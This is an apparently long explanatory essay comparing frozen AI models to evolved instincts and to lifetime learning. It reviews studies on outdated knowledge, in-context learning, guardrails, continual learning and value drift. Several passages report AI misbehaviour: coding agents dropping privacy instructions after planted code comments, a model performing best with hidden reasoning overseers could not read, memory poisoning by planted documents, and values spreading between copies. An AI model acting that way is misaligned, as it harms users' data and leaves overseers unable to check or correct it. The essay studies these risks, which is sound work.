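If training resembles evolution, a frozen model should be brittle mainly when its input gives no sign that conditions have changed, or when a trained response is strong enough to override that sign. Clearly stating in the input that a rule has changed should usually be enough for the model to adapt. Persistent memory would lengthen the model's "lifetime", so it should add knowledge and skill without much effect on values. Weight updates from use would be more like further evolution. They would need a lot of data and could alter the instincts themselves, including the tendency to refuse harmful requests. It would be evidence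 against the comparison if frozen models regularly failed to follow plain corrections, or if notes saved in memory were enough to change a model's values a great deal.

### Training as learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope is a leading researcher in shard theory, an approach to AI alignment. In an interview with Pope, Filan (2023) says the approach focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues against using evolution to predict how AI will develop. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. People who expect one often cite humans, whose abilities grew dramatically in a short period of evolutionary time, and who now use contraception although evolution selected their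 ancestors for having descendants.

Pope thinks the explosion happened because human culture preserved some of what individuals learned, whereas in most species nearly all of it disappears when they die. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers do not train a model for a billion steps, delete it and then slightly adjust the starting point for the next one, so they have no comparable loss of learning to prevent.

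Pope also denies that humans are an example of a system that trained in one environment and then failed in another. Each person's brain starts afresh and learns from its own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are the results of different training runs. The differences between them provide little evidence of how one trained model will behave when its conditions change.

This is a good objection to the human example, but it doesn't apply to every animal. Selection on dark beaches shaped how turtle hatchlings respond to light, and they now respond the same way on lit beaches. This is close to what happens when a frozen model meets new conditions.

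Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, makes the lifetime comparison in more detail in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a broad, human-like ability to work things out. He compares evolution to the engineers, and the genome to the code they write for training and running a model. A lifetime of learning corresponds to training, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained model.

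Byrnes expects engineers to design AGI's learning method instead of leaving it to an automated search, for several reasons. People invented and programmed the well-known learning algorithms. A search like evolution's would be very slow if each attempt had to learn about the world from scratch. Byrnes also expects that any method the search found would run inefficiently, because nobody would understand it well enough to fit it to the computer.

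The size of the genome supports a related point, that people acquire almost all their knowledge during their lives. The genome holds less than one gigabyte of information. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has more than 100 trillion synapses, or connections between nerve cells. At one bit per synapse, they would hold 12.5 terabytes, at least 12,500 times as much as the genome. Byrnes later added that the number of synapses is a poor measure of stored information, but still thinks the conclusion holds.

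Learning is also part of how people think. Someone working on a hard problem may discover something in the first five minutes that they need in the next five. Byrnes says a brain that kept its knowledge and habits but could no longer update them would be "like an amnesiac". Byrnes therefore expected AGI to keep learning in use, and doubted that training would produce a frozen model that could extend its own knowledge without limit.

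Byrnes considered that doubt the weakest part of the argument. It rests partly on an incentive problem. If training rewards a model for answering questions about a biology textbook, the model can succeed either by learning from the book when given it or by already knowing what it says. The more the model already knows, the less it gains from being able to learn. This problem didn't arise in evolution because the genome is too small to store the textbook's contents.

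Models have nonetheless become good at learning in context. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that they learn and adapt very well within an input of a million tokens (short pieces of text). This ability weakens the argument about incentives, though even a long input is temporary.

If training resembles lifetime learning, a frozen model should do well on short tasks but get worse as a job goes on and new material builds up. Notes should help only partly, as a diary helps someone who cannot form new memories, while weight updates should help much more. Weight updates would also change the model's values roughly as an adult's values change, gradually and toward whatever behaviour its new experience rewards. Pope expects that training a model to do something in one situation will mainly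 make it do similar things in similar situations. If small updates on a narrow task caused large changes in unrelated values, that would be evidence against this view.

### Where Pope and Byrnes differ

Pope and Byrnes agree that evolution is too unlike AI training to be much of a guide, but they disagree about how worrying the comparison with lifetime learning is. Pope sees some danger in AI systems that choose or refine their own training data, because a model's values depend more on its data than on its design, and feedback loops could change those values in ways people would not accept. Pope thinks developers can manage this risk, although the longer-term effects of training models on other models' outputs are harder to predict. Pope also expects AI systems to need new data from a field before they can get much better at it.

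In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes (2025) objects that Pope explains how people pass on ideas but leaves out how they pick the good ones and build on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics despite receiving no new data, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense. An AI system that could do this in every field might go far beyond what it learned in training.

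The learner Byrnes describes would also create its own mismatch by changing its circumstances, whereas most animals in the previous section faced changes from outside. Each discovery would give it new options, including some its developers had never considered, and its values would have to guide its choices among them.

Byrnes describes two opposing views on whether an AI's values would keep up with its abilities. Optimists, including Pope, argue that knowing what one wants is usually easier than knowing how to get it. A person can oppose making a deadly virus without knowing how to make one. An AI that has learned human preferences could likewise apply them to things that nobody yet knows how to do.

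Pessimists reply that experience corrects false beliefs but not bad values. A system can correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but it may achieve a bad goal without any sign of error. If the pessimists are right, continual learning could steadily improve a system's knowledge while doing nothing to preserve its values.

Byrnes leans towards pessimism about systems that learn by themselves, but is less worried when people are involved in nearly every step. In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available models could accumulate discoveries only within a single input or through further training, and that observing them could not settle the argument. Byrnes's prediction is therefore harder to test than Pope's. If a closely supervised model kept its values through a few updates, that would support Pope, but Byrnes could reasonably answer that the model had not discovered enough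 to test those values.

### Why neither comparison fits well

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has called training on internet text a "crappy evolution", but he is wary of comparing AI systems with animals. A zebra can run within minutes of being born because evolution built that ability into its brain, whereas developers train language models to imitate documents that people wrote. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), another of Patel's interviews, Karpathy says that developers are building something more like ghosts.

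Patel objected that evolution mostly provides a way of finding knowledge, while training provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that training does both, because a model picks up facts and also develops the internal machinery for learning in context. He suspects that models rely too heavily on the facts, and would like to remove some of them while keeping the machinery. Amodei places training somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

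Patel also roughly calculated how much a model stores per token in training and in context. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's language model Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights can hold about 0.07 bits per token of training text. While running, the model stores about 320 kilobytes per token of input, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the input to working memory. This division does not quite match how either genes or an adult's memories store information.

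Genes and weights also do different jobs. In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, Erden and Faltings (2025) stress that a genome guides processes in cells, which build the body as they respond to each other, rather than serving as a blueprint of the body. Some genes control whole groups of other genes, so a small change can have a large but orderly effect. In one experiment, researchers altered the control of eye development in fruit flies, and fairly complete eye-like structures grew on the wings. A network's weights need no such development because they are already the finished network.

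For the same reason, Erden and Faltings expect trouble when a network learns something new. They describe training as a single round of selection, which starts with random patterns of weights and strengthens the useful ones. Further training acts on the entire network instead of adding new patterns to it, and destroys some of the patterns already there.

Two other differences concern how people make and use models. Animals of one species vary, and the Nevada meadow got its butterflies back because butterflies elsewhere still used the native plant. A popular AI model runs as many identical copies with the same flaws. The copies can also share what they learn, which Patel regards as an advantage over human workers, but a bad lesson could spread just as easily. Developers also choose what a model trains on, so they can include examples of a rare emergency before any user encounters one, whereas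 turtles' ancestors had no beaches with street lamps to adapt to.

If these differences matter most, a frozen model's brittleness should depend mainly on what its training data covered. It might be reliable at one task and poor at another that looks equally easy to a person, and all its copies should fail on the same tasks. Continual learning that updates the weights should damage unrelated abilities and values unless developers take steps to prevent it. Developers could also undo the damage by restoring a saved copy, which no animal can do. If a model kept learning for a long time without special protection and showed no such damage, that would be evidence against this view.

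### Fixed drives and open-ended learning

Mayr's open programs leave room for experience, but innate drives such as hunger and fear still influence what an animal learns. An AI system that keeps learning could similarly have a fixed part that determines what counts as a reward and another part that learns how to get it. Byrnes thinks future AGI may well be built this way, with engineers writing both the learning method and the reward.

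In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that each had two neural networks. One chose the creature's actions and changed as it learned. The other judged whether the creature's situation was good or bad, and stayed fixed for life. In the first generations, most of the judging networks rewarded the wrong things. Learning then made the creatures worse off, because they got better at running towards predators or avoiding food. Once selection had improved the judging networks, learning quickly produced useful behaviour. So open-ended learning makes it more important to get the fixed part right.

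Animals evolved separate drives for things that usually led to descendants, such as food, safety and mates. A single drive to have as many descendants as possible, with the rest left to learning, would not have worked. An animal finds out how many grandchildren it has too late to learn from it, if ever, and many animals die before they see their offspring. Because the separate drives are only indirectly tied to reproduction, following them doesn't always lead to more descendants.

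Byrnes explores the consequences through a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to be good at passing on their genes. Ev gives people a powerful ability to learn and innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it until it works, and then leaves people alone until 2025.

On her return, Ev finds that some of the drives she gave people misfire. The liking for sweetness once led people to nourishing food and now also leads them to ice cream. The drive to explore keeps some people indoors playing video games. The drives have not changed, but people have invented things that satisfy them more directly than anything in the test environment did. Even with a frozen reward, an AI system might likewise discover ways to score highly that its developers never imagined, and a better learner would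 be more likely to find them.

People have also acquired goals that conflict with Ev's design. Some take a drug to reduce their hunger, and many use hormonal contraception. Others care intensely about their tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Hardly anyone aims to maximise the number of their descendants, although people now know enough to try.

Enquist and colleagues' bird keeps its liking for sweetness however much it learns. Ev's humans show that such a fixed drive gives only limited protection against value drift. The drive keeps the reward the same, but what an individual pursues also depends on what it discovers and how it comes to see its own drives. Tests of an AI system with this design would therefore have to examine how it behaves as new options appear, as well as confirm that the fixed part is unchanged.

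Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who think Ev should be fairly satisfied because humans have not died out and most still want children. Byrnes replies that that depends on exactly what Ev wanted, which the story leaves open. Either way, Ev would be surprised, and AI developers might be too.

The animals alive today make fixed drives look more dependable than they are, because lineages with bad ones died out. But those failures do not show that good drives would be as hard for engineers to design, because evolution works by trial and error even when a problem is easy.

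Developers also have advantages over Ev, who neither watched people nor stepped in for 100,000 years. They can test a system in isolation, try to read its internal workings, and supervise it while it learns. Byrnes doubts that testing before release can give much confidence in a system that will develop new ideas later. Supervision during use could help more, if people can follow what the system is doing.

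Byrnes also considers giving AI systems social and moral drives that people are happy with, and then accepting whatever the systems come to want after learning and reflection. People already do something similar with each new generation, whose choices they cannot predict. A developer who took this approach would endorse a process instead of a set of values, and could no longer measure drift against the released version's values.

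## Tests of frozen models in changed conditions

If a frozen model is like a turtle hatchling, it should do well on material that resembles its training and fail when conditions have changed. Researchers can test this by giving a model text, tasks or rules newer than its training data. The results differ for knowledge, skill and values, and they depend heavily on what else is in the model's input.

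### How quickly knowledge ages

*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about statutes, describes early work by Lazaridou and colleagues, who found that language models did worse on texts written longer after their training data ended. On FreshBench, a later set of test questions, newer models were more capable, but their performance often declined faster after release.

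Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, isolated the effect of age by training a separate small model on each year's web text, starting with 2013. They then tested the models on text from other years. If *L*(*s*, *t*) is the error of a model trained on year *s* when it predicts text from year *t*, the extra error due to the gap is

Δ*L*(*s*, *t*) = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*).

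The subtraction corrects for some years' text being harder to predict than others'. The extra error was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years. It grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text, as is the case for every released model.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on English text published before 1931 and measured how badly it predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Its errors rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found a similar rise in several models trained on historical text. A modern model's errors stayed fairly flat across the same events, so the later events were not simply harder to predict.

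For large current models, the trend depends on the task. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, and on predicting which papers a scientific article cites, using articles from 2012 to 2025. Scores rose over the years on the news questions and fell on citation prediction. Much of this material predates the models, so the trends mostly reflect how hard each year's material is rather than the models becoming outdated.

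The same study implies that test results go out of date even when people use exactly the version the developer tested. Across 19 openly available models and 12 sets of dated questions, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than an average of all past years did. On a set of programming problems, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the latest available result was a year old instead of a month old.

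A frozen model can look up to date because the part of the world it is asked about has hardly changed. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) examines 20 cases in which OpenAI's GPT-4o followed medical guidelines published after its release. Some of these guidelines kept advice from earlier versions. Others gave advice that was already in the medical literature, or asked for something general, such as empathy.

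Some people use language models to check whether the papers in a reference list exist, and this task produced the closest thing to a misfiring instinct in these tests. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models on papers from 2024 and 2025, which its researchers assumed were newer than most of the models' training data. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged genuine references 35 to 62 percentage points more often than they did with older papers. The models probably treated unfamiliar papers as fake, a rule that works fairly well for papers that were around during training but badly for later ones.

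However, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised far fewer false alarms than Flash, although Google trained both on data up to about the same date. *HALLMARK* attributes the difference to the later rounds of Pro's training. Developers can apparently change how a model responds to something it does not recognise, even if they cannot supply the missing knowledge in advance.

### Does skill age too?

Models have often scored lower on programming problems published after their training than on older ones. Their skills may have gone out of date, or they may have seen the older problems and their answers during training, which would have inflated their scores on those problems.

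*Test of Time* (2025) supports the second explanation. It used a language model to write questions based on scientific papers and tested eight leading models on them. Over 26 months, it found no decline after the models' training ended. It also used a language model to reword programming problems that had shown a clear decline, without changing their solutions, and the decline disappeared. Rewording a problem should not repair an outdated skill, but it can prevent a model from recognising a problem it has seen before.

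This is fairly good evidence that general reasoning and programming skills do not decay within two years. It is weaker evidence about skills that depend on local or recent details, such as a team's way of writing code. The methods for solving programming puzzles change slowly, so there may have been little mismatch to detect.

### New behaviour from fixed weights

A frozen model's output depends on its weights and on its input. In symbols,

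output = *f*(*W*, *x*),

where *W* stands for the weights and *x* for everything the model is currently working with. (Many models also choose words partly at random, which the formula leaves out.) Freezing the model fixes *W* but not *x*. In-context learning and persistent memory both work by adding to *x*, and so does a search tool, when the software around the model looks something up and puts the results in the input. None of this helps unless training has produced weights that make good use of new information.

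Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from 1930 or earlier, before digital computers existed. It could still write some very simple Python programs when its input included a few examples. In one case, the input contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, and it did far worse than a model trained on the modern web.

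Current models can do much more, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test that Chollet (2026) introduced. The player enters an unfamiliar game with no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that a model sometimes completed a level without learning how the game worked, so its success did not help it later.

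OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. The model learned each game as it played, with no change to its weights. In a run with more reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize cautions that the games are much simpler than most real work because they have fixed rules and definite goals.

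Astra's score depended greatly on what it could carry forward from one step to the next. With the same amount of reasoning, it scored 54.8% when it kept only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning. With notes alone, it scored at most 62.7%, even with the most reasoning. Snorkel AI, which runs a test of learning across sequences of related tasks, reports a similar pattern for an older model, GPT-5.4, which averaged 0.189 when it learned from its ordinary input and 0.104 when it relied on a notepad.

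Written notes, which people can check, therefore seem to lose much of what a model has worked out. Astra did best with a form of memory that even ARC Prize could not read.

These results are evidence against the idea that a frozen model has only instincts. A hatchling's response links one kind of cue to one kind of movement, whereas Astra's weights let it work out what to do in games it had never seen and change its behaviour as it found out more. The way a frozen model learns from its input stays fixed, and that way of learning can be good or bad. The maze agents, for example, explored too little. The improvement since March came from developers replacing frozen models with better ones.

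### Where adaptation to the input stops

Giving a model the right information does not guarantee that it will use it properly. In February 2026, *CL-bench* reported that the best model it tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of tasks that required new knowledge from the input. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.1, but a medical study from October shows that part of the problem remains.

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to recommendations in clinical guidelines. A change might add a treatment, alter a dose, or restrict who should receive a drug. They gave 14 models the old recommendation along with evidence from the updated guideline, and judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything important in the new advice.

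| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the new advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (a small open model) | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Even the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, left out or distorted something in more than a fifth of its answers. Larger models generally did better, but greater size within a model family did not reliably narrow the gap between recognising a change and fully applying it. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen's answers, chosen to include many difficult cases, and judged 144 incomplete, but only 61 of these clinically wrong.

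Only a minority of these failures are cases of an old response overriding new information. Qwen failed to include the new advice fully in 41.5% of its answers, but only 5.9% of all its answers retained outdated content. More often, it missed a qualification, got the strength of a recommendation wrong, or applied the advice to the wrong patients. Longer recommendations were harder to incorporate fully, which also suggests trouble with detail.

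Old advice persisted most when a guideline changed the strength or certainty of an existing recommendation. It appeared in 10.7% of those answers, compared with 3.0% when the guideline added something new. Telling Qwen to prioritize the revised evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but barely affected how often it fully included the new advice. The input included the old recommendation, so some of the outdated content may have come from there and not from the weights.

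Someone can also forget to supply the new information, or not realise that the model needs it. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, warn that a model may then mix outdated facts into otherwise sound reasoning. Their test estimates when a model's knowledge ends, which developers do not always disclose. People can use that date to tell when a model needs a search tool.

### Right once, but not every time

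The tests so far change the world around a model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, tests a milder change by varying the wording, picture or details of simple questions. It has 136 groups of four closely related questions. Some involve counting objects in a photograph or following a drawn arrow, and others involve reordering letters or following an instruction exactly. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without search or other tools.

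The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%.

The stricter score punishes small lapses severely. If a model gets *c* of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

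where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. This equals 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, and 1/15 for four. A group's score is the product of its four questions' scores. So a model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a group right scores only 1/3 for that group.

By that standard, the best models are more consistent than their single-try scores suggest. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

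A model that answers correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next has the ability it needs but does not always use it. This does not look like a misfiring instinct, which produces the same wrong response every time.

About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. This explains most of the consistent failures, even though they look more like instinct. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with mathematics. In 8% of wrong answers, however, the model answered a familiar version of the question and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false assumption, which is very close to an instinct that misfires. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a famous riddle after someone has altered the condition that made the answer correct. An AI model sorted the errors, so these shares are approximate, though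 a second model's classifications mostly matched.

The failures were also narrow. A model that failed one question in a group was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one group on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question but mostly got the other three right. This fits the view that AI models have their own pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which is hard to predict from either evolution or human learning.

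Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the 86% does not show how often models fail on ordinary simple questions. It also can't be compared directly with the human score of 91%, because people answered one question from each group once, rather than all four questions four times. The exam shows that the best models still make simple mistakes, but only a small part of the evidence points to instinct-like brittleness.

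### Norms that change after training

Few studies test whether a frozen model keeps applying the norms of its training period after those norms have changed. Most of the evidence comes from models of the past and from systems that enforce content rules.

Historical models absorb the values of their period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", one model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger model, given a neutral newspaper opening, wrote a birth notice. The first prompt was leading, so these examples show that the models can express the prejudice, but not how often they would.

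In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people talked with either the 1930 model or GPT-5.5 and predicted how it would judge morally contested situations. People tend to think the past was more moral than the present, and talking with the 1930 model weakened that belief more than talking with GPT-5.5 did. This suggests that the 1930 model's values differed noticeably from modern ones, although the researchers were studying the people, not the model. The two models also differ in much more than the age of their training data.

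Modern models may be tied to their own period in the same way. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compares the opinions of GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with surveys from different years. It suggests that the models are closer to recent opinion partly because present-day people rated their answers during training. If so, a frozen model should become less aligned with public opinion as that opinion changes, but showing this would require repeated surveys after the model's release.

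None of these studies tests whether a model adapts when told that a norm has changed. Researchers have come closer with guardrails, models that check whether content breaks a set of rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes a test in which the same image is acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another. Existing models often recognised risky content but did not reliably follow the policy they were given. *SingGuard* (2026) offers an explanation. Guardrails with fixed rules often learn to link surface features of content directly to a verdict, so putting a new policy in the input may not change the verdict.

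This resembles the earlier example of the newly approved medicine. The proposed remedy is to train the guardrail on the same content under many different policies, so that the correct verdict depends on the policy. The trained model is still frozen, but its training has rewarded it for reading the current rules. *SafePyramid* (2026) also tests whether models can apply unfamiliar rules supplied this way. Following a written content policy is still a narrower task than revising a moral outlook.

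A frozen set of values could also slow change in the values of the people who use it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) explores this with equations and simulated users, without testing any AI model. Each user has a personal assistant that holds a picture of the user's values. At every step, the picture moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. The user's values move a fraction α of the way towards the picture, and a fraction *w* of the way towards the values that best suit present conditions.

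Suppose that conditions change at a steady speed *v*, that all users have the same values, and that nothing happens at random. The equations then imply that users end up trailing behind conditions by a distance of

(*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant's influence, α is 0 and the gap is *v*/*w*. If α is 0.1 and λ is 0.02, the gap is six times as large. If the assistant never updates its picture, λ is 0 and the gap keeps growing. The users may not notice, because in the model they trust an assistant that agrees with them, whether or not either is keeping up. An assistant with frozen weights could still update its picture through persistent memory, so frozen weights alone would not cause this problem. How strongly real assistants influence their users' values is an open question, and the figure used for α is an assumption.

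### Behaviour that shifts while the weights stay fixed

A frozen model can also behave differently at the end of a long task than at the beginning. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated how groups of AI agents might behave when they work together over many interactions. Among the groups that drifted, task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6%. Because the results are simulated, they illustrate a possible problem but are not evidence of how often it occurs.

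In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave real coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row, along with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, an agent might have to export users' records without removing personal details, which favours usefulness over privacy. In some runs, the code contained comments opposing the instruction, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a notice that outside auditors had found a serious breach of privacy law. The researchers ran each combination of model and conditions ten times, and mostly used an automatic search of the code to check whether the agent had obeyed.

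The three models drifted in different directions. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 increasingly broke instructions that went against security or privacy. When comments urged GPT-5 mini to favour security over speed, it obeyed the instruction at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 rarely disobeyed without such comments, and it resisted them in the speed-versus-security test. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed its instructions, but under pressure it moved away from privacy and exported personal details it had been told to remove.

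Violations were more frequent when the instruction conflicted with a value the model seemed to hold strongly, the comments pushed against the instruction, and the agent had already worked through more tasks. The experiment does not establish how much each factor contributed. All three models are small and date from 2025, and the tasks forced them to choose between two options, a choice that a real programmer could often avoid.

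Some violations may not have been mistakes. An agent that reads about a breach of privacy law has a reason to stop exporting personal details, and a careful employee might do the same. But the agent cannot easily tell a genuine notice from a fake one, so anyone able to edit the code could use the agent's concern for security to make it disobey its instructions.

This shift is too temporary to count as value drift. In GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5, it seems to come from values already trained into the weights, which gained influence as arguments for them built up in the input. Starting a new session clears that input, but the comments stay in the code, and the agent will read them again the next time it opens the file.

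## Experiments on models that keep learning

A system that learns continually can keep what it learns after a session ends, and factories offer one of the clearest examples of why this is useful. The engineering company Bosch regularly adds product configurations while older ones stay in production. A model that predicts when machines will need maintenance has to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the earlier ones. The machines also generate too much data for the company to store it all and retrain the model from scratch each time.

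*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on Bosch data covering 25 configurations over five years. Measures related to maintenance cost were more than 40% lower than with the alternatives, which included ordinary further training on new data and a separate model for each configuration. Several of those alternatives also learned from new data, so the reduction probably came from learning without forgetting.

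*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compared learning with freezing more directly, using monitors that predict when a robot is about to fail. After deployment, only the monitor's final step, which turns its internal readings into a prediction, kept learning. In simulation, this monitor did better than a frozen one on four of five sets of tests. But the 95% interval for its advantage on the main set reached zero, and no single monitor did best on every set.

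Language-model agents can also keep learning from their work. *ESCROW* (2026) replayed feedback from a business system in everyday use, in four rounds that each covered 15 days and 210 cases. Each round revised a bank of stored guidance, so the agents learned through persistent memory rather than through their weights. One version kept the cases it had solved earlier and checked revisions against them. In a version without this record, the share of old cases solved in at least one of several attempts fell from 85.7% to 70%. Keeping the record protected old lessons, and both versions learned new cases about equally well.

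### Forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training on a new task changes weights that an old task depends on. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this a collision between new and old knowledge and describes three main remedies.

Rehearsal saves examples from old tasks and mixes them into the new training. Saving them takes storage and can raise privacy problems. Regularisation adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to old tasks. Architectural methods freeze the old weights and add new parts for each task, but the tasks then benefit less from each other.

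Researchers often measure forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in a model's scores on earlier tasks. If *m*(*j*, *i*) is the score on task *i* after training on task *j*, and there are *N* tasks, then

backward transfer = [1/(*N* − 1)] × Σ [*m*(*N*, *i*) − *m*(*i*, *i*)],

where the sum covers every task except the last. A negative result means the model has forgotten something, and a positive one means later training improved its earlier work.

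Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to alignment in *LifeAlign*. They trained a language model with seven billion weights on six sets of preferences in turn, on qualities such as instruction following, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. The scores below are percentages that average two measures of word overlap with a reference answer and a rating by another language model.

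| Training method | Backward transfer | Final average score |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, with no protection | −13.4 | 22.3 |
| Penalty for changing important weights | −8.8 | 26.1 |
| Rehearsal of stored examples | −4.5 | 32.2 |
| Small learned prompts, with little change to the model | +1.9 | 18.8 |
| All six tasks together | – | 38.0 |

A network can also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. After training on a long series of tasks, parts of the network may stop responding to new examples, so it learns more slowly than a fresh network. Protecting a model against forgetting can cause a similar problem by leaving too little of it free to change. The learned prompts in the table had the best backward transfer but the lowest final score.

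*Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* (2026) found the same pattern in systems that inspect products for defects. One method forgot little, but it had not detected defects well to begin with. Another gained accuracy on older categories when it first learned them, but lost it in later training. A low rate of forgetting is therefore a good result only if the system first learned the task well.

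### Three routes to value drift

A network's values can also change without any forgetting. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this could happen after release: training on data that nobody chose for safety, reflection that reorganises a system's goals, and the spread of values between copies through shared memory or shared updates.

Before release, developers can choose a model's training tasks and remove those that reward bad behaviour. A model that learns on the job instead learns from the work it does, and some work, such as sales, might reward manipulation. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. An attacker could also feed a system harmful examples one at a time, which are harder to spot than a whole data set submitted at once.

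This route has the most experimental support. Researchers have repeatedly shown that training a model on a narrow task can change its values more broadly, but they mostly used data they had prepared rather than data from a released system's ordinary work.

The case that reflection could change an AI's values rests mainly on argument. A system might notice that helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty sometimes conflict, and respond by ranking one above the others. It might also change its mind about a fact its values depend on. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, concluded that personal identity consists only of psychological continuity, and then argued that people should not care greatly about their own future while ignoring other people's. An AI that valued conscious welfare and then came to doubt that consciousness exists might keep that value, attach it to something else or give it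 up.

Other researchers doubt that AI systems will reflect on their highest goals just because they reflect on how to achieve them. The essay replies that questioning a subgoal takes much the same skill as questioning a highest goal. This reply is plausible, but it does not show how often such reflection would change a system's values, or in which direction.

A few observations support the third route, spread between copies. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to share prompts that bring out the same persona in other conversations. Copies with shared memory would not need people to do this. The researcher Alex Mallen argues that values which include a desire for long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give a copy a reason to influence later ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a planted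 document can alter an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later, and reports finding no benchmark that tests for such threats. These cases show that text can carry behaviour between sessions, but not that it can permanently change what a population of copies values.

### Which training stage sets values

How much drift to expect from an update depends partly on the kind of training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied two stages that usually follow a model's initial training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers to the same question.

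The researchers asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. They calculated drift as

*M* = *v*(after) − *v*(before),

where *v* is the average probability of one of these stances. They call any such change value drift, whether or not the developer intended it.

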